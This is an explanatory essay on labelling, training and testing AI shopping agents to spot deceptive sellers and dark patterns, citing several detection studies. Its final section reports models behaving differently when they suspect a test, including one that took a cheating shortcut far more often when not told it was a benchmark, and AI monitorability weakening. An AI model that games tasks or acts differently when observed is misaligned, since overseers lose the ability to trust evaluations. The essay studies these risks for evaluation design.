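Experts with a written rubric can label any page, but they tend to look for tricks and may apply the label "deceptive" very broadly. In *50 Shades of Deceptive Patterns*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 6,725 images containing 10,421 deceptive design patterns and built a detector, DP-Guard. They examined 2,000 popular apps and websites and found at least one pattern on 49% of the websites. An agent that refused to use any of those sites would be useless. The title of an interview study about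 automated detection, *What I'm Interested in is Something that Violates the Law* (2026), suggests that regulators may want a narrower standard.

Experts also disagree. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, had two annotators independently label the same 20 websites. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. After the annotators discussed their differences, it rose to 0.74 on another 20 sites. One of them then labelled the remaining 60 sites alone. A developer who skips the discussion will train the model partly on one annotator's labelling habits.

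The last source is later evidence of harm, such as refunds, complaints and disputed card payments. This is closest to what users care about, but it covers only the harm they notice, so it misses most inflated filtration figures. Buyers also return honestly described products that disappoint them, and the evidence can take months to arrive.

### Four questions instead of one

A developer can split the standard into four questions and label each from whichever of these sources suits it, instead of merging the sources into a single "deceptive" or "honest" label. The table shows how this works for the purifier seller's line "9 in 10 customers recommend it".

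| Question | Answer | Best source of the label |
|---|---|---|
| What is claimed? | Expressly, that 90% of customers recommend the purifier; by implication, that they did so freely | A copy test |
| Is it supported? | The percentage may be correct, but the implied claim is false | The seller's records, or a ruling based on them |
| What is left out? | The seller paid the reviewers | The same records, read by an expert |
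| Does it matter to this user? | Yes, if the user relies on other buyers' opinions; perhaps not, if the user is choosing by laboratory tests | The user |

Separate answers show where an agent goes wrong. An agent might call the line deceptive because it has miscalculated the percentage. A single label would count that answer as correct, and the agent would then make the same mistake with an honest seller.

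The developer also has to record what the agent could have found out, since nothing on the purifier page reveals the payments. If the training label is just "deceptive", the model can only learn to distrust high recommendation rates in general. An agent that has only this page should answer that the figure is unverified and worth checking against independent reviews. A second version of the example could include a forum post in which a reviewer mentions being paid, and the agent should then find and report the post.

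### Training methods

The simplest method is *supervised training*, in which the model learns to reproduce correct answers to labelled examples. It works well for teaching the four questions, but a model can easily learn the wording of deceptive pages instead of the reason they deceive. The best protection is to include pairs of examples with the same text but different facts. For example, "Only 2 left" should appear in one shop where the basket accepts an order for three and in another where it doesn't, so that the model can't get both right without checking the basket.

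A developer can also train with *written principles*. The model drafts an answer, criticises it using the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten version. A principle such as "say what a buyer would probably miss" can apply to tricks no example covers. But the model has to interpret the principle, and any misinterpretation will spread through the training data.

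In *reinforcement learning*, the agent shops in a simulated store and earns rewards based on its actions. The developer controls the store, and so knows how many purifiers are in stock and whether the trial renews. The agent can also practise whole tasks, including removing an unwanted warranty after noticing it, which agents in the DECEPTICON experiments sometimes failed to do.

If deceptive offers are too common in training, an agent can earn a high reward by flagging everything. Suppose it earns 1 point for flagging a deceptive offer and loses 0.2 points for flagging an honest one. If 50 of 100 offers in the simulated store are deceptive, an agent that flags everything scores 50 − 10 = 40 points. If only 2 of 100 are deceptive, it scores 2 − 19.6 = −17.6 points. It would be safer to base most of the reward on the value of the goods the user ends up with, minus everything paid for them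 and a penalty for any interruptions. Missing a good bargain would then lower the agent's reward, just as a bad purchase would.

### Honest pages that push hard

Many honest sellers use bold type, countdowns to real deadlines and pop-ups that praise the product. If every forceful page in the training data is deceptive, the model will learn to detect forceful selling instead of deception.

Existing detectors already mistake some legitimate designs for deceptive ones. In *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (2026), 91% of an automated detector's flags were correct (its precision), and it found 88% of the dark patterns (its recall). Its false positives, about 7%, included cookie banners and assertive but legitimate marketing pop-ups.

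The training data should therefore include four kinds of page in similar numbers. One purifier seller advertises a high-pressure clearance sale that really does end on Sunday. Another advertises an equally high-pressure sale that restarts every Monday. A third calmly states the filtration figure with its test conditions, and a fourth states it just as calmly without them. Because tone doesn't predict honesty in this data, the model has to rely on the facts. The calm deceptive pages matter as much as the high-pressure honest ones, because a model that associates deception with pressure will classify anything written like a specification sheet as honest.

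### How well do models detect deceptive design?

The study by Sun and colleagues, published in March 2026, gives an unusually full account of a model's errors. The researchers tested an agent running on GPT-5 on 100 websites of data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. California law gives people the right to request a copy of their data from these companies, but some make this difficult. The agent went through the request process on each site, stopping before it submitted anything, and reported which of eight dark patterns it had found. The researchers tried four sets of instructions for the agent and compared its answers under each with the annotators' labels.

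The study reports accuracy, precision and recall but not the false-alarm rate, which can be worked out from them. Let *A* be accuracy, *P* precision, *R* recall and *π* the share of cases in which the pattern is really present. A case here is one pattern on one site. Wrong answers are either misses or false alarms, so

1 − *A* = *π*(1 − *R*) + *πR*(1 − *P*)/*P*.

With the fullest instructions, *A* was 86.7%, *P* was 88.0% and *R* was 74.4%, which gives a *π* of about 37%. False alarms therefore made up about 3.8% of all cases, or 6% of the cases without the pattern. The last column of the table comes from the same calculation.

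| Instructions | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions only | 60.1% | 61.0% | 23% |
| Plus the role of a regulatory auditor | 73.3% | 49.9% | 42% |
| Plus worked examples | 74.0% | 79.9% | 11% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 74.4% | 88.0% | 6% |

Telling the model that it was an auditor made it more suspicious but no better at telling real patterns from false ones. It found more of the real patterns but raised nearly twice as many false alarms. The worked examples then removed most of the false alarms without reducing recall, and the further gain from step-by-step reasoning was not statistically significant. These results come from prompting rather than training, but they suggest that an agent given a stern principle without examples may accuse too many sellers.

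The improvement from examples is probably somewhat overstated, because Sun and colleagues wrote most of the examples from the annotated sites and then scored the agent on those same sites. They removed details that would identify a company, but the examples still described the kinds of tricks the agent would encounter.

Results varied widely by pattern. The agent found every case in which a distracting element competed with the one the user needed, and 91% of cases with unnecessary steps. It found only 40.5% of cases of hidden information, such as a disguised link or a section that leaves out a way to submit the request. Hidden information is the pattern closest to a trial renewal in small print. The agent did worst when it had to notice an omission or combine details from several pages.

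Other detectors have the same weakness. Most of the tricks missed in *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* were several clicks deep. Cuvin and colleagues tested models as detectors on the DECEPTICON tasks and found that they were right at 32% to 71% of individual steps, depending on the model. A detector is little use if it notices a pre-selected warranty only after the agent has paid.

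All of these studies concern page design. They show little about whether a model can tell that a filtration figure came from a small test chamber, because the model would need to find evidence elsewhere. A developer shouldn't treat a good score on dark patterns as evidence that an agent can judge product claims.

### A rubric from the seller's side

Companies that run AI sales agents need to check them for deception too, and one has published its method. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a trial of Javo, a sales chatbot, on 100 live websites. Human auditors labelled conversations using seven categories, without knowing which seller they were reading. A buyer's agent could use the same categories to record what a seller's agent does, although it could check some more reliably than others.

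| Label | Meaning | What a buyer's agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claim | A statement that the site's own data doesn't support | The site's data, or outside evidence |
| Unauthorized offer | A discount or term the site doesn't allow | Confirmation at the checkout |
| False scarcity or urgency | "Only 2 rooms left" when 14 are available | A stock check |
| Invented social proof | Popularity or reviews missing from verified data | The seller's records |
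| Missed handoff | The seller deflects a request for a human | The conversation |
| Missed disclosure | The seller evades the question of whether it is a bot | The conversation |
| Pressure after refusal | Another push after a clear no | The conversation |

The labels are specific enough for different auditors to apply in much the same way, and they cover pressure as well as falsehood. But the site's data counts as true under the rubric, so a sales agent can repeat a catalogue claim that the purifier "Removes 99.9% of particles" without committing a violation. The labels also don't cover a seller who describes the free trial but leaves out the renewal. A buyer's agent would need two more categories, for true statements that mislead and for omissions that matter to the user.

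Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with having no agent. Auditors found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its turns, against 0.56% for an agent running on a leading general-purpose model with the same tools and filters. They found prohibited pressure tactics in 0.01% of Javo's turns and 0.05% of the other agent's. The auditors reviewed about 2,000 conversations for each agent, with a median of eight messages for Javo and six for the other. If the agents wrote half the messages, pressure tactics appeared in roughly one of Javo's turns and three of the other agent's, which is too few to show a difference. The gap in unsupported claims, at roughly 12 turns against 34, is more convincing. The auditors also read 1,000 conversations with human salespeople, but Tannenbaum gives no corresponding rates for them.

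These results need outside confirmation. Tannenbaum runs the company that sells Javo, and the study had no independent statistical review.

Javo learned first from 1.65 million examples of sellers' messages, then from 190,000 pairs in which the preferred message had led towards a sale. A further 34,000 examples taught it limits, such as not inventing discounts. Without those examples, it scored slightly higher on a sales benchmark (7.13 out of 10 instead of 7.01), but its score on a test of following store policy and completing account tasks fell from 73% to 58%, below the 65% of the model it started from. Training on successful outcomes had apparently made it worse at following rules, and a fairly small set of examples prevented this. An agent trained to get users the best deal could similarly learn to ignore spending limits or bluff to sellers, unless its training includes examples that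 forbid it.

### Should sellers meet the agent's own standard?

AI developers publish documents that set out how their models should behave, including how honest they should be. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution instructs its model Claude not to lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, including by creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective framing. The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec say that, by default, models should not mislead users by stating falsehoods or by deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

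By that measure, most of the purifier listing would be unacceptable if the agent wrote it. The agent couldn't sincerely call the purifier the world's best, quote the particle figure without mentioning the test chamber, or leave out the renewal.

An agent should judge sellers by a looser standard than its own because their roles differ. The user relies on the agent for impartial advice but knows that the seller wants to make a sale. Groundless praise for a product is ordinary puffery from a seller, but it would betray the user's trust if it came from the agent. An agent that held sellers to its own standard would accuse nearly all of them of deception. Still, a single standard would be simpler to train, and it would avoid the oddity of an agent excusing in others what it must never do itself.

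The agent should apply the strict standard when it presents a seller's claims as its own. It can let the seller boast, but if it repeats the boast to the user as fact, it is responsible for the false impression. The same applies to the particle figure and the trial. When judging whether the seller is deceptive, the agent should use the more lenient test that the law applies to sellers.

Both documents also tell models to treat instructions in web pages and other third-party material as information rather than as commands. This is the right response to hidden text that tells AI readers to rank a product first, but it doesn't help with an ordinary false claim, which contains no instruction. Anthropic's constitution asks for scepticism towards unreliable websites, but a developer still needs something like the four questions to make that scepticism specific.

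### Reporting the results

A test report should give both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate for each tactic, because an average can hide a serious gap, such as the 40.5% for hidden information. To be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, a tester needs to run the agent on about 300 honest pages without a single false alarm, since 0.99<sup>300</sup> is about 5%.

The report should also count the tasks that the agent failed to finish. In the data-broker study, the agent's software reported success on 95% of the 100 sites, but a stricter check reduced this to 87%. Sun and colleagues left the failures out of their accuracy figures. If dark patterns were equally common on the failed sites, the agent found about 65% of all the patterns (0.87 × 74.4%), not 74%. They may well have been more common there, because some sites may be deliberately hard to get through.

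A developer should keep whole families of tactics out of the training data and then test the agent on them, because testing on new pages isn't enough if the pages use familiar tricks. For example, the developer could train the agent without any subscription traps and then test it on them. Rare tactics need particular attention because new tricks are always rare at first. Sun and colleagues identified 14 patterns but tested only eight, because the other six appeared fewer than 20 times each, which was sensible for their statistics. A developer can make up for the shortage of examples by paying people, or setting other AI systems, to invent ways of misleading the agent in a simulated store.

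### Agents that notice the test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises the test. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

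A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that. Anthropic's constitution, quoted in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), asks Claude to behave consistently "whether or not you think you're being tested or observed". But in 43% of transcripts, Anthropic's audit found signs inside Mythos 5.2 that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. cheema complains that the company gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

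In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, though peralice calls the work very tentative.

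*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied six models at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the evaluation's purpose substantially improved its results if the stated purpose was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. This may be compatible with peralice's finding, because peralice's line mentioned behaviour and so hinted at the purpose. The experiments also used different models and tasks.

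If the purpose of a shopping test matters most, the test should hide it. The agent should receive an ordinary request to buy a purifier, in a store where most offers are honest and nothing mentions deception. The tester can then repeat the test and add a line saying that the test measures whether the agent notices misleading claims. Suppose the agent catches 60% of them in the first version and 85% in the second. The 60% figure is a better guide to what the agent will do for a user, because it caught 85% when it was looking for tricks.

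Reading the agent's reasoning can help a tester tell whether it suspected a test, but this check may become less reliable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind the AI Security Institute's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some properties monitors depend on are weakening faster than they had expected.

Developers therefore also need evidence from real purchases. Hsu and Arnesen compared test results with similar decisions in actual use and found that all six models did worse in the tests. A deception test could also understate an agent's performance, for instance if the agent mistakes it for a test of obedience and buys whatever the page offers. To check for this, a developer could sample completed orders, with users' permission, and have people compare the sellers' claims and charges with what the agent told the user. The developer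 should also sample offers that the agent rejected, because honest offers wrongly rejected as deceptive would not appear among completed orders.
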